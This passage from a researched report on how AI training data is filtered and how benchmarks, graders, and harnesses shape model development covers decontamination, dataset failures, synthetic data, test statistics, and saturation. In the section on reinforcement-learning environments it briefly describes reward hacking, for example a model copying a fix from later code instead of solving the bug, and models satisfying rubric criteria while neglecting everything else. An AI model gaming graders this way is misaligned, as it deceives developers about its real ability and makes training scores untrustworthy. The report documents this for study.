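| Science and technology | 6.9 | 4.0 | 3.4 | 2.3 | 33% |
| Code | 2.4 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 19% |
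| Mathematics | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 35% |
| Total | 111.0 | 52.7 | 19.5 | 9.7 | 9% |

### Removing test questions

Test questions and their answers often appear on the web, and a model trained on them may get a misleadingly high score. Reflection AI removes a document if it contains at least 30% of the 13-token sequences in any test question. A 50-token question has 38 such sequences, so a document that copies 24 consecutive tokens from it would be removed. However, the filter would miss a copy in which one token in every 13 had been changed. For programming problems, the company therefore also uses language models to look for questions that are the same in substance.

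Removing copied test questions from training data does not always lower a model's scores. Li, Fang and colleagues deleted the MMLU and HellaSwag questions they could find in their training data and retrained their model. Its score rose slightly on both tests, from 51.8% to 52.7% on MMLU and from 77.9% to 78.4% on HellaSwag. Exact copies probably explain little of that model's performance on these tests, though rewritten questions could still have helped.

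### Comparing datasets fairly

One model might outperform another because of its design, training method or data. To isolate the effect of data, DataComp-LM keeps everything else the same. Researchers choose a dataset, train a standard model on it and run 53 standard tests. The smallest model has 412 million parameters and takes 26 GPU-hours to train, while one with 6.9 billion takes at least 3,700. Across ten datasets, results at these two sizes had a correlation of 0.84, so small experiments are a reasonable guide to which data will work better in larger models.

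Li, Fang and colleagues found large differences between datasets when they trained 7-billion-parameter models that differed only in their training data, using about 280 billion tokens for each. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects where guessing scores 25%, the model trained on FineWeb-Edu scored 37% and the one trained on their own dataset, DCLM-Baseline, scored 51%. Llama 2, a Meta model of the same size, had scored 46% after training on seven times as much text, though it differed from these models in more than its data.

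Penedo and colleagues used the same approach to build FineWeb, training more than 70 models with 1.7 billion parameters each. They trained two on each version of the dataset, using different random samples, to reduce the effect of chance. Selecting educational pages raised the MMLU score from 33% to 37% and the score on ARC, a set of school science questions, from 46% to 57%.

Li, Zhou and colleagues have since compared CuraWeb with four other public datasets, including Nvidia's Nemotron-CC and Dolma 3, which was used to train Olmo 3. For each dataset, they trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens. In HellaSwag, a model chooses the most sensible ending to a short passage, and GSM8K consists of arithmetic word problems.

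| Dataset | MMLU | GSM8K | HellaSwag | Average of ten tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 28.0% | 3.6% | 67.2% | 44.3% |
| Dolma 3 | 40.6% | 3.8% | 66.9% | 45.3% |
| Nemotron-CC | 36.3% | 2.6% | 72.8% | 45.7% |
| DCLM-Baseline | 39.2% | 3.7% | 71.6% | 46.3% |
| CuraWeb | 47.2% | 8.2% | 71.1% | 48.1% |

CuraWeb's average is 1.8 points higher than DCLM-Baseline's, and the gap was about the same after a trillion tokens. But almost all of the gap comes from MMLU, a harder version of MMLU, and GSM8K. On the other seven tests, the average difference is only 0.3 points. The team selected pages partly for knowledge, educational value and reasoning, so one would expect a gain on exams. DCLM-Baseline, from 2024, beat Nemotron-CC and Dolma 3 on average, so newer public datasets are not clearly better for general purposes.

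What counts as good data depends on the task. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that selects web pages resembling the practice questions for chosen tests. Models trained on these pages matched DCLM-Baseline's results on those tests with less than half the computation. Training on unfiltered data took about ten times as much computation as the method to reach the same results on easy science questions, but less than twice as much on a test of identifying what a pronoun refers to. On tests the method had not targeted, its models did worse than models trained on ordinary filtered data.

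### How strict should a filter be?

The best filter depends on how much training a developer can do. In *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024) showed this for models that learn to match pictures with captions. They started with 128 million pairs and applied a popular filter that keeps the best-matching 10%. After training on 128 million examples, counting repeats, the filter improved the average score by 7.5 percentage points. After about 450 million examples, the unfiltered data gave better results.

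This is because a model learns less from an example each time it sees it. By 450 million examples, the model trained on filtered data had seen each pair more than 30 times. To simplify, suppose a good example is at first four times as useful as a poor one, and its usefulness halves with every five repetitions. After ten repetitions, it is only as useful as a new poor example.

Repetition may not be the only reason. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* found a similar pattern in language models that saw each page only once. Keeping the top 3% of the text worked best for training runs of about 10<sup>20</sup> operations, 10% for about 10<sup>22</sup>, and 30% for 10<sup>23</sup> and above. Larger models may be better at learning from text of mixed quality. However, *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) found no clear trend and attributes the difference between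 the two results to extrapolation. This is a fair objection to the 30% figure, but the shift from 3% to 10% falls within the range of training runs the first paper covered.

Reflection AI's experiments also support looser filters for larger models. The company divided its English web text into 20 equal parts by quality. Its smallest trial models did best with the top three parts, and its largest did best with the top six. For the final model, it kept nine parts, or 45% of the text, and repeated the best pages up to about twice.

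*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* found that, with enough training, unfiltered text trains better models than filtered text, but it tested samples of at most 10 billion tokens. Larger samples needed much more training to reach that point. Extrapolating to the full 240 trillion tokens, the paper estimates that a training run would need about 10<sup>30</sup> operations before unfiltered text beat text filtered by a standard set of rules. That is about 2,000 times its estimate for the largest training runs so far, and it assumes that the trend holds for a dataset 24,000 times larger than any it tested. The "unfiltered" text had also already gone through extraction, so the result does not show that all cleaning is unnecessary.

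The same experiments suggest that bad text does surprisingly little harm to a large enough model. The researchers added documents whose words were in random order, sometimes several times as much text as the original. A model with 15 million parameters got worse, but in most cases one with 330 million eventually did better with the scrambled documents than without them. Scrambled documents still show which words tend to occur together. False statements could do more damage, since a model can't recognise them by their form. But in a small check of four exam subjects, pages that supported the correct answer were at least ten times as common as pages that contradicted it.

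Small experiments can favour filters that are too strict for the final model, because a small trial doesn't run out of good pages, while the full training run has to repeat them. Reflection AI deals with this by shrinking the available data in proportion to the length of each trial, so that a small model repeats each source about as often as the final one will.

### When cleaning fails

Some problems stay hidden for years because nobody can inspect the whole dataset. In 2008, researchers at MIT released 80 Million Tiny Images, collected by searching the web for tens of thousands of nouns and shrinking the results to 32 × 32 pixels. The nouns included racist and sexist slurs. After Vinay Prabhu and Abeba Birhane drew attention to this in 2020, the creators withdrew the dataset, explaining that it was too large, and the pictures too small, for people to check reliably. By then researchers had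 used it for 12 years and had taken from it the photographs in CIFAR-10, the dataset used to test capsule networks.

LAION-5B, a 2022 dataset of more than five billion links to captioned pictures, had gone through automatic safety filters. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported more than 3,000 suspected images of child sexual abuse in it, about 1,000 of which outside organisations confirmed. LAION withdrew the dataset and reissued it in August 2024 without 2,236 of the links. Such images are very hard to find because they make up a tiny share of the total. A filter that wrongly flagged one picture in a thousand would raise more than five million false alarms. LAION instead compared its links and images with lists from child-protection organisations, which avoids most false alarms but finds only material already reported. Withdrawing the dataset did not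 change the models that companies had already trained on it.

Wrong labels are less shocking but much more common. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used software to flag doubtful labels in ten well-known test sets and paid people to check them. They estimated that at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong on average, and about 6% in ImageNet's validation set. Such errors can change which model looks best. With corrected labels, ResNet-18 would outperform the larger ResNet-50 if the originally mislabelled pictures were only 6% more common. The training labels were produced in much the same way, so they presumably contain similar errors, which larger networks may have been better at learning to reproduce.

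*"Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work"* (Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues, 2021) reports interviews with 53 people who were building AI systems in India, Africa and the United States, mostly for uses such as health care and farming. Of these, 92% had experienced at least one "data cascade", in which an early problem with the data causes a series of later ones. For example, a model trained on clean pictures might make errors after its release because the camera is dusty or has moved slightly. The interviewees often discovered such problems late, when they were expensive to fix. The researchers attribute this partly to incentives, because employers and journals reward work on models more than work on data.

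### Can synthetic data remove the limit?

Developers can respond to these difficulties by using language models to write new training text or rewrite existing text, and many now do so instead of relying only on what they find on the web. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) lists large-scale synthetic data as one of its four main sources, alongside web pages, code and PDFs. Reflection AI followed its main training run of 23.8 trillion tokens with an 850-billion-token stage in which 90% of the data was new. Much of the new data consisted of problems, tutorials and discussions that language models had produced from real papers, textbooks and code. For instance, a model would turn a derivation from a research paper into a problem by supplying the background and withholding the result.

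Rewriting a limited supply of good text can help a model learn more from it. The Chinese company Moonshot AI tested this in 2025 for its Kimi K2 model. A model trained ten times on the same encyclopedia text answered about 24% of the questions correctly on a test of facts, compared with about 29% for a model trained once on each of ten rewritten versions.

Synthetic data still needs much of the usual cleaning. Reflection AI had to choose good source material, remove duplicates and benchmark questions, and check what the models wrote. Checking is easiest for code and mathematics. When a programming problem had solutions but no tests, the company built tests from cases where several solutions agreed, and confirmed that known wrong answers failed them. For tutorials and discussions, it relied on other language models to judge accuracy and clarity, which can make the same kinds of mistakes as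 the models that score web pages.

Compute also limits how much text a model can rewrite. Writing 10 trillion tokens with a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 1.4 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, more than it takes to train a model of that size on 2.6 trillion tokens. Generating text also uses chips less efficiently than training does. It therefore makes more sense to rewrite a small amount of good text than the whole web.

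Errors may also accumulate. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov et al., 2024) describes a series of models, each trained largely on the output of the one before. Rare material gradually disappeared and the text became worse. Other researchers later avoided this by adding synthetic text to the original data instead of replacing it, which is closer to what developers do. But this means developers still need the original data.

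Whether rewritten text could replace the poorer parts of the web depends on why those parts help large models. They may contain information that better pages lack, which rewriting the better pages would not supply. Or they may help mainly by keeping a model from memorising its training data, which synthetic text might do better. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* raises both possibilities, but its experiments did not include synthetic text.

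## How does the choice of test steer what gets built?

When researchers change a dataset, a kernel or a network, they need to know whether the change helped. Since the late 1980s, the usual way to find out has been the common task method. An organiser gives everyone the same training data, tests each system on unseen examples, and ranks the results in a public table by a single number. Researchers then work on whatever raises that number, so the choice of test affects what they build.

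*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) explains that such a score estimates how well a system will do on new cases if the test examples are a random sample of the same kind of cases and played no part in building the system. For example, with 10,000 test images and a true accuracy of 90%, the score will usually be within 0.6 percentage points of the truth. The estimate becomes less reliable when many people use the same test and report only the best result. If 1,000 equally good systems took this test and their errors were independent, the top score would be about a percentage point above that system's true accuracy.

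### From speech contests to ImageNet

The method came from DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department, which had funded AI for decades without measuring much. According to a DARPA-commissioned history cited by Koch and Peterson, programme managers in the 1980s judged projects partly by how nervous the speakers looked. Speech recognition had a particularly bad reputation. In 1969, John Pierce of Bell Labs compared its appeal to funders with that of schemes for turning water into gasoline.

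In 1985 a DARPA manager, Allen Sears, proposed a contest in which teams would transcribe recordings they had not heard before. The team with the most correct words would get the grant, and every team would have to share its methods. His colleague Charles Wayne ran the first contest in 1987 with two entrants. Carnegie Mellon University entered a system of hand-written rules, and the company BBN entered a hidden Markov model, which learns from recordings how likely each sound is to follow another. BBN won narrowly, and when five more teams joined the following year, the statistical approach won easily.

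Counting correct words is a crude measure, since a missed "not" counts the same as a missed "the". But it settled a dispute that years of argument had not. Linguists had dismissed hidden Markov models as "dumb engineering", but could no longer do so once the models transcribed more words correctly than the rules did.

Liberman (2016) writes in *From Human Language Technology to Human Language Science* that DARPA wanted to get past roadblocks in translation as well as speech. Translation is harder to score because a sentence can have many good translations. Early contests relied on human judges, who were slow and expensive. In 2002, researchers at IBM introduced BLEU, a formula that scores a translation by counting the short word sequences it shares with human translations. Developers could then test every small change to a system.

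BLEU also shows how a convenient test can favour one approach. In 2006 Chris Callison-Burch, Miles Osborne and Philipp Koehn compared its scores with human judgements and found that it greatly underrated a rule-based system relative to statistical ones. A laboratory that relied on BLEU alone would have undervalued rule-based translation.

The common task method soon spread beyond government programmes. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) recounts how David Aha, then a graduate student, put a collection of datasets online at the University of California, Irvine, so that researchers could compare learning algorithms on the same data. MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, became a standard test for computer vision, and the ImageNet competition ran from 2010 to 2017. By then most entrants were competing for publication rather than grants. According to Koch and Peterson, record scores had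 gradually replaced theoretical novelty as a requirement for acceptance at the main machine learning conferences.

### Does competition explain the field's speed?

Donoho (2023), a statistician at Stanford, argues in *Data Science at the Singularity* that the way researchers share work explains AI's rapid progress better than any particular invention. He identifies three practices: publishing data, publishing code that others can run, and competing on a public challenge. When a field has all three, a researcher can rerun another team's experiment within minutes of hearing about it, change one part and post a new score.

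He thinks progress is slower where shared data, shared code or a common challenge is missing. The Netflix Prize, a $1 million contest to predict film ratings, had shared data and a public ranking, but teams generally did not share code. In clinical medicine, researchers may publish their methods, but privacy rules often keep others from seeing the patient data. Many other fields share data and code but have no common challenge, so researchers don't focus on improving the same result.

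Donoho goes further and suggests that deep learning was replaceable. He thinks that if it had not taken off in 2012 and the transformer had not followed in 2017, other methods given the same money and talent would have produced many striking improvements. He points to designs that could have matched AlexNet's gain in 2012 with much less computation. But researchers identified those designs years later, when they already knew what result to aim for. Matching AlexNet also does not show that a design would have kept improving for another decade.

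The period Donoho describes also had far more computing power. He estimates that the world's total grew perhaps 10,000-fold after smartphones appeared, and that better ways of organising computation added another factor of 1,000. This makes it hard to attribute the speed-up to the sharing practices.

Contests have also run for a long time without a breakthrough. Biologists have competed to predict protein shapes since 1994, but the large jump came only in 2020, with DeepMind's AlphaFold 2. In the Fragile Families Challenge, teams used a detailed sociological dataset to predict how young people's lives would turn out, and every model did poorly. The data may have been too sparse or left out what mattered, and a competition can't fix either problem.

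Sharing code no longer seems essential for the leading companies either. Koch and Peterson note that OpenAI stopped releasing full papers and code after GPT-3 in 2020, and its models have improved a great deal since, though companies can still learn from what others publish. Donoho's argument seems better at explaining how quickly good ideas spread than where they come from.

### The benchmark lottery

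Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021), in *The Benchmark Lottery*, tested how much a ranking of models depends on the tasks used. They ranked about 55 language models by their average score on every possible choice of four tasks from SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks. The 70 resulting rankings had six different winners. When the team compared the top three models instead of only the first, nearly 60 of the 70 rankings disagreed with each other.

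The choice of tasks in a test can change which model wins. Suppose one model scores 80% on reading comprehension and 60% on word meanings, while another scores 71% on both. The second model has the higher average, but the first wins if the organisers leave out word meanings. Dehghani and colleagues point out that averaging favours models that are fairly good at everything, although a user may need only one of the tasks.

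The experiment shows that the choice of tasks can determine which model ranks first, but not that a much better model would lose. The count treats a change of order the same whether the gap between models is ten points or a tenth of a point. Many of the models were variants of the transformer that differed only in details such as how they scale the numbers passing through them, so the leaders could have been nearly equal. Some SuperGLUE tasks are also small. COPA has 500 test questions, so chance alone typically moves a score of 70% by about two points.

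Small differences can still matter if researchers build on the winner. Dehghani and colleagues argue that a model with a reputation as the best attracts more tuning and follow-up work, which makes it better. They add that a method that arrives late has to work well with the techniques that earlier entrants developed. In fields without agreed tests, such as recommender systems, researchers can also choose tests that suit their method.

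A new test can draw attention to a neglected design. In 2020, Tay, Dehghani and others released the Long Range Arena, a set of tests on very long sequences. S4, a state-space model, was slightly worse than a transformer at predicting ordinary text, but it succeeded on one of these tests, Path-X, when transformers still did no better than chance. That result helped persuade people to take state-space models seriously, and Mamba grew out of the same work.

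### Did benchmarks narrow research?

Koch and Peterson argue that benchmarking helped turn AI research into a monoculture devoted to ever-larger deep learning models. If researchers need a record score to publish, their safest plan is to make a small improvement to the method that holds the record. They may also stop measuring other qualities. Early machine learning papers often included a learning curve, which plots accuracy against the number of training examples and shows which method learns from the least data. Tables of final scores have largely replaced these curves, so a method that needs little data gets less credit for it.

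Their statistical evidence is the rate of publication on different methods from 1993 to 2018. Work on deep learning began to rise sharply in 2013, while work on its rivals stayed roughly level even though the field was growing fast. This fits a monoculture, but we would also expect it if deep learning was simply better than the alternatives.

Their history also suggests that benchmarks alone do not narrow a field. For about 25 years before 2012, researchers competed on benchmarks, and decision trees, support vector machines and Bayesian models were each popular for a time. Benchmarks twice helped an unpopular method win, first with hidden Markov models and then with neural networks. The field narrowed only after one approach began to improve reliably with more data and computing power, which large companies could afford. A scientist at Apple told Koch and Peterson that adding data and computing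 power at least guarantees some improvement, while intellectual breakthroughs are unpredictable.

*The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation* describes benchmarks and large networks as reinforcing each other. Benchmarks rewarded accuracy, at which large networks excelled, and because it was hard to explain how those networks worked, people had few other ways to judge them. This is more plausible than blaming benchmarks alone. It would also explain why methods with other merits, such as being easy to interpret, did well enough until one approach became far more accurate.

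The computer scientist Moritz Hardt defends benchmarks in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. He accepts most of the criticisms, and adds that researchers ignored the statistical advice to keep test sets locked away. Yet model rankings stayed largely the same across datasets. Models that did better on CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny pictures, generally did better on ImageNet too, and models that did better on ImageNet did better on many other datasets. Researchers also built ImageNot, a dataset the same size as ImageNet but otherwise as different as they could make it. When they trained the main model designs of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, the ranking was the same.

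A model's accuracy on one set of photographs was a poor guide to its accuracy on another, even when the sets were similar, but the better of two models usually remained the better one. This is good evidence that the winners did not owe their success to quirks of ImageNet. It is a weaker answer to Koch and Peterson, because researchers can only compare designs that somebody has developed, and all these tests measured accuracy at recognising images.

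Hardt also thinks the defence is weaker for language models. Developers train these models on different and often secret data, so one model may do better only because its training data included more material like the test. Researchers can reduce this problem by giving every model the same training on the task before testing it.

Another difficulty with combining many tasks into one ranking is that adding weak models can change which model comes first. Suppose the ranking counts how often each model beats another, and model A beats model B on two of three tasks. A leads by two wins to one. Now add two weak models that beat A on the third task but lose every other comparison with A and B. A then has six wins and B has seven, so B takes the lead although neither has changed.

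Using more varied tests might reduce the risk of monoculture. In *How Artificial Intelligence Steers the Course of Science*, Spelda and Stritecky (2026) suggest favouring benchmarks whose results are hard to predict from existing ones. A new test that always ranks models in the same order as an old one gives developers no reason to build anything different.

### Tests as training signals

A benchmark influences a model through its developers' choices, but a test can also change the model directly as part of training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a program called a grader scores the attempt, and the training software adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, learned to reason this way on mathematics and coding problems whose answers a program could check.

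One common method, GRPO, has the model attempt the same task several times and compares each score with the average. If one attempt in four succeeds, the average is 0.25, so the successful attempt gets +0.75 and each failure gets −0.25. If all four succeed or all four fail, every attempt gets zero and the model learns nothing from that task. Tasks therefore have to be difficult but not impossible. If a model succeeds 2% of the time, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − 0.98<sup>k</sup>, which is 15% for 8 attempts and 73% for 64.

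The tasks need a setting where the model can act, called a reinforcement learning environment. It might be a folder of code with a bug to fix, or a copy of a travel website where the model must find the cheapest flat. Barber and Denain gathered the views of 18 people at AI laboratories and at companies that build these environments for an article that Epoch AI published in January 2026. They concluded that creating good environments and tasks had become a key bottleneck.

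Money does not seem to be the main constraint. A single task typically cost $200 to $2,000, and a copy of a website about $20,000 to $300,000. Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in a year, while OpenAI was projected to spend about $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026. Mechanize, which builds environments, estimated that training used about $2,400 of computing per task, so a bad task can waste more money on computing than it cost to make.

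Interviewees said that finding experts to write tasks was easier than managing them and checking the quality of their work. They were most concerned about reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing what the designers intended. In a bug-fixing task, for instance, the model might look at later versions of the code and copy the fix. Preventing this can take many rounds of revision.

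Graders also fail to measure some things that people care about. Many programs can pass the same tests, but some are easier to maintain, and a model gets no credit for writing one of those unless the grader measures maintainability. One founder expected rapid growth in office tasks such as filing expense reports, because laboratories look for work that is valuable and easy to quantify. This selection would resemble the hardware lottery, except that what people can measure affects which abilities they train.

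### What a program can check

In July 2025, AI researcher Jason Wei generalized this into a prediction. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, he argues that the easier a task's solutions are to check, the easier it is to train AI on that task. Training works best when people agree on what counts as a good solution and a program can check many solutions at once, within seconds each, and rank them. The ranking must also closely match the solutions' real quality.

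Sudoku is hard to solve but easy to check. Anyone can propose a new diet in a sentence, but finding out whether it works takes years. Wei expects AI to solve, within a few years, every solvable problem that has all the properties that make solutions easy to check. He also expects AI to have a "jagged edge", with much greater ability on tasks that are easy to check. One of his examples is finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of a fixed size. Google's AlphaEvolve made progress on problems of this kind by proposing solutions, scoring them and improving the best ones.

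Wei supports his law by noting that most AI benchmarks are easy to check and that AI has solved most of them. But he also says that a benchmark that is hard to check would struggle to become popular. The record therefore contains few hard-to-check tasks, and it can't show how much worse AI would have done on them. The prediction is also hard to disprove because it covers only "solvable" problems, and any problem AI failed to solve could be called impossible.

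People can also make a task easier to check. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to mark, and good test cases do the same for many programs. Somebody has to write the key or the test cases first, but software can then reuse them thousands of times. Some of the gaps that Wei predicts should therefore shrink as people build better checks, so they look more like delays than permanent limits.

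Shunyu Yao, who worked with Wei at OpenAI, was more optimistic about how widely training transfers between tasks. In *The Second Half* (April 2025), he recalls training an early language model to play text-based games. It needed millions of steps to get better at one game, and the improvement did not transfer to others. He thinks reinforcement learning now generalises because models start with broad knowledge from pretraining and can reason before they act. He says one recipe now works for software, creative writing and difficult mathematics.

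If he is right, inventing a method for a single task matters less than choosing what to test. A specialised method might improve results by 5%, he writes, while the next general model improves them by 30% without aiming at that task. He therefore wants tests that are closer to real work. Most tests give a model a task and let it work alone until it finishes, but a customer service agent has to keep talking to the customer. Tests also usually treat each task separately, whereas a software engineer gets better at working on a company's code over time. Developers have less reason to give models long-term memory if no test rewards it.

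### Do the gains carry over?

Wei and Yao would both expect large gains on tasks that a program can check. They seem to disagree about how much those gains help with other tasks, and the evidence is mixed. One founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to create but transfer less well to other abilities, and another interviewee thought that demand for them might be shrinking. Both comments are impressions from people who sell or use environments, rather than measurements.

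Maggie Huan and colleagues ran a more direct test in 2025, training the same 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics alone in two ways. With reinforcement learning, the model also improved on other kinds of reasoning and largely kept its general abilities. When it learned by imitating worked solutions, it often got worse at tasks outside mathematics. This supports Yao to some extent, but the other tasks mostly had answers that the researchers could mark automatically. Finding out whether training on mathematics also improves essays or business plans would require someone to judge them.

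*Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Culture* (2026) examined the benchmarks that developers choose to highlight in their announcements and found that many are presented as measures of general knowledge or reasoning but mostly test science and mathematics. A model could make large gains on these tests with little change in its ability to give good advice.

Developers can also train directly on tasks that have no simple check by using another language model as the grader. In his talk *Reinforcement Learning without Verifiable Rewards* (2026), Will Brown of Prime Intellect, which sells tools for this kind of training, discusses giving the grader a rubric, or list of criteria. A rubric for a medical answer might award points for asking about other medicines and for recommending urgent care when the symptoms require it. This makes part of the judgement explicit, but the model being trained may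 learn to satisfy the listed criteria while neglecting everything else.

Hardt notes that model graders also tend to favour their own output. Statisticians can correct some of this bias by comparing a sample of the grader's judgements with reliable human ones. But when the model under test is at least as good as the grader, even the best correction helps no more than doubling the number of human judgements would. A laboratory with 500 expert ratings and a model grader would learn no more than one with 1,000 expert ratings alone.

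## What happens when models outgrow the tests?

When a score stops rising, the models may have stopped improving, or the test may be too easy to measure further improvement. In the second case, someone needs to write a harder test.

Limits on measurement can still limit models' ability, because developers use tests to decide what to build. Nathan Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3, says in the lecture *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* that a good internal test mainly provides the statistical power to decide between models. Developers who use a test with too little power will discard some good changes and keep some bad ones.

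### How many questions does a comparison need?

Suppose a model would answer a share p of all questions of some kind correctly, and a test contains n of them, chosen at random. The score will typically miss p by about one standard error:

standard error = √(p(1−p)/n)

With 200 questions and p = 0.5, this is 3.5 percentage points, so the score will be within about seven points of the truth 95% of the time.

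Comparing two models is harder, because both scores contain errors. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is √2 times as large, or 5 points in this example. Measuring the difference to within one point at 95% confidence takes about 19,000 questions, the number at which 1.96 × √(2p(1−p)/n) falls to 0.01. Even then, a true gap of one point would reach statistical significance only about half the time. Raising that to 80% would take about 39,000 questions.

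Developers need far fewer questions if both models answer the same ones. Questions that both get right, or both get wrong, have no effect on the difference between their scores. For two models of nearly equal accuracy, the standard error becomes √(d/n), where d is the share of questions that only one of them gets right. Unrelated models with p = 0.5 disagree on half the questions, so the test still needs 19,000. But two versions of the same model tend to fail on the same questions. If they disagree on only 10%, about 3,800 questions are enough.

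To see how imprecise tests limit progress, suppose a team tries 20 changes to a model. Half would raise its accuracy by one point, and half would lower it by the same amount. The team keeps every change that raises the test score. If the effects add together, a perfect test would give a gain of 10 points.

| Test | Chance of judging a change correctly | Expected gain from 20 changes |
|---|---|---|
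| 200 questions, different for each version | 58% | 1.6 points |
| 200 questions, same for both | 67% | 3.5 points |
| 10,000 questions, different for each version | 92% | 8.4 points |
| 10,000 questions, same for both | 99.9% | 10.0 points |

With the smallest test, the team loses most of the improvement its ideas could have produced. This is the clearest way poor measurement can hold back ability. The effect is much weaker for large improvements, since even the 200-question test would nearly always detect a 15-point gain.

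Scores also vary between runs on identical questions, because language models' output is usually partly random. The Olmo 3 team ran 14 models three times each. Lambert reports that scores typically vary by 1.5 points on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and by 0.2 points on MMLU. He treats a one-point gap between two companies' announcements as noise.

Repeating a test reduces this variation but cannot make up for having few questions. AIME, an American mathematics contest, has 30 questions a year. With 32 attempts at each question, the 2024 score varied by only about half a point between runs. The score is therefore a precise measure of how well a model does on those 30 questions, but it could easily be nine points off as an estimate of the model's general ability at contest mathematics.

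### Saturation and wrong answers

A test is saturated when scores are so high that it no longer separates better models from worse ones. Suppose one model makes half as many mistakes as another. If their error rates on a 200-question test are 20% and 40%, the better model gets 40 more questions right. If the rates are 2% and 4%, it gets only four more right, which could easily be luck.

Errors in a test's answer key make it saturate sooner. If 5% of the official answers are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly should score about 95%. Lambert says most tests level off at 90–95% for this reason. A score above the limit set by these errors is a warning sign, because the easiest way for a model to reproduce a wrong answer is to have seen it in training.

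Humanity's Last Exam shows how quickly scores on a hard test can rise toward the maximum. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built it from 2,500 expert-written questions in many subjects. The best score on the full set was 8% in early 2025, according to the paper by Phan and colleagues that introduced the test. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 53% in mid-2026, although it refused to answer 9% of the questions. In November 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2% with tools. The setups differed, so these figures give only a rough idea of the pace.

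The starting score was low partly by design, because the organisers rejected questions that existing models could answer. That rule also made questions with wrong official answers more likely to be accepted, because a model that answered them correctly was marked wrong. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the official answer was oganesson. But oganesson does not occur naturally, is probably a solid at room temperature, and is expected by chemists to be reactive.

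In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that about 29% of the chemistry and biology questions had answers that conflicted with published research. The exam's makers found less disagreement among experts, about 18% for a similar group of subjects and 15% overall. If all the answers in that 15% were wrong, a perfect model would score about 85%, and a model at 74% could gain only about 11 more points rather than 26.

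The makers have since issued HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, scored Claude Opus 5.5 at 68% on it in October 2026. Removing doubtful questions makes the score more meaningful but less precise, because fewer questions remain. The standard error is about 1.5 points at that score, compared with 0.9 at 74% on the original exam.

Such problems are common in newer tests too. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, list the latest benchmark reviews by the research group Epoch AI. One benchmark passed, three were flawed, and too little information had been published about four to reach a verdict. Some agent tests, in which a model carries out a task rather than answering a question, have much larger flaws than a few wrong answers. In the original version of one airline customer service test, a program that did nothing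 passed 38% of the tasks.

### The software around the model

A test of an agent also measures the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions and manages its memory. In ARC-AGI-3, a model plays simple games without instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. Its score depends on how few actions it needs compared with people. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, scored 100% with a harness adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize's *Results*, and 70.3% with the standard harness.

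The harnesses differ mainly in memory. In the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between steps and condenses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a fuller comparison for the previous version of the model, at six settings for how much it reasons before acting.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
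|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Moving from low to maximum effort more than triples the score with the standard harness but makes almost no difference with the adapted one, where scores are so close to 100% that there may be no room for improvement. The harness can therefore change the apparent value of an improvement as well as the score itself. The run at maximum effort also cost less with the adapted harness, at about $17,000 instead of $26,000.

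OpenAI and ARC Prize have disagreed about which harness to use, and both have a reasonable case. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8% in the official harness, and OpenAI complained. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* attributes that score to the harness discarding the model's reasoning after every action, and reports OpenAI's argument that a benchmark always measures the technical setup along with the model. ARC Prize replied that a common setup makes comparisons fair, and it now publishes both results. A common harness is better for ranking models, although it may suit some better than others. The harness that brings out a model's best performance is more informative about what the model can do.

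Comparisons over time need the same care. The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, is only partly right. The rise from 7.8% to 99.9% involved a change of harness, but scores on the standard harness alone rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in about two months, and most of that gain must have come from the model.

Less visible details can matter as much. Lambert describes three bugs in the software running Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 that kept the model's success rate at using tools below 20%. After engineers fixed them, the same weights succeeded 99.9% of the time. GPT-5.2 scored 6 to 15 points higher on a test of command-line work when it had three to five times as long. Safety filters can have a larger effect than time limits. Claude Fable 5 scored 93% on GPQA Diamond, a harder subset of GPQA, when another model answered the questions it refused, but 56% when refusals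 counted as failures.

### Tests that resemble work

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. A single number is convenient but can hide differences between models. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee showed that Astra was two points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 overall but three points behind it in software engineering.

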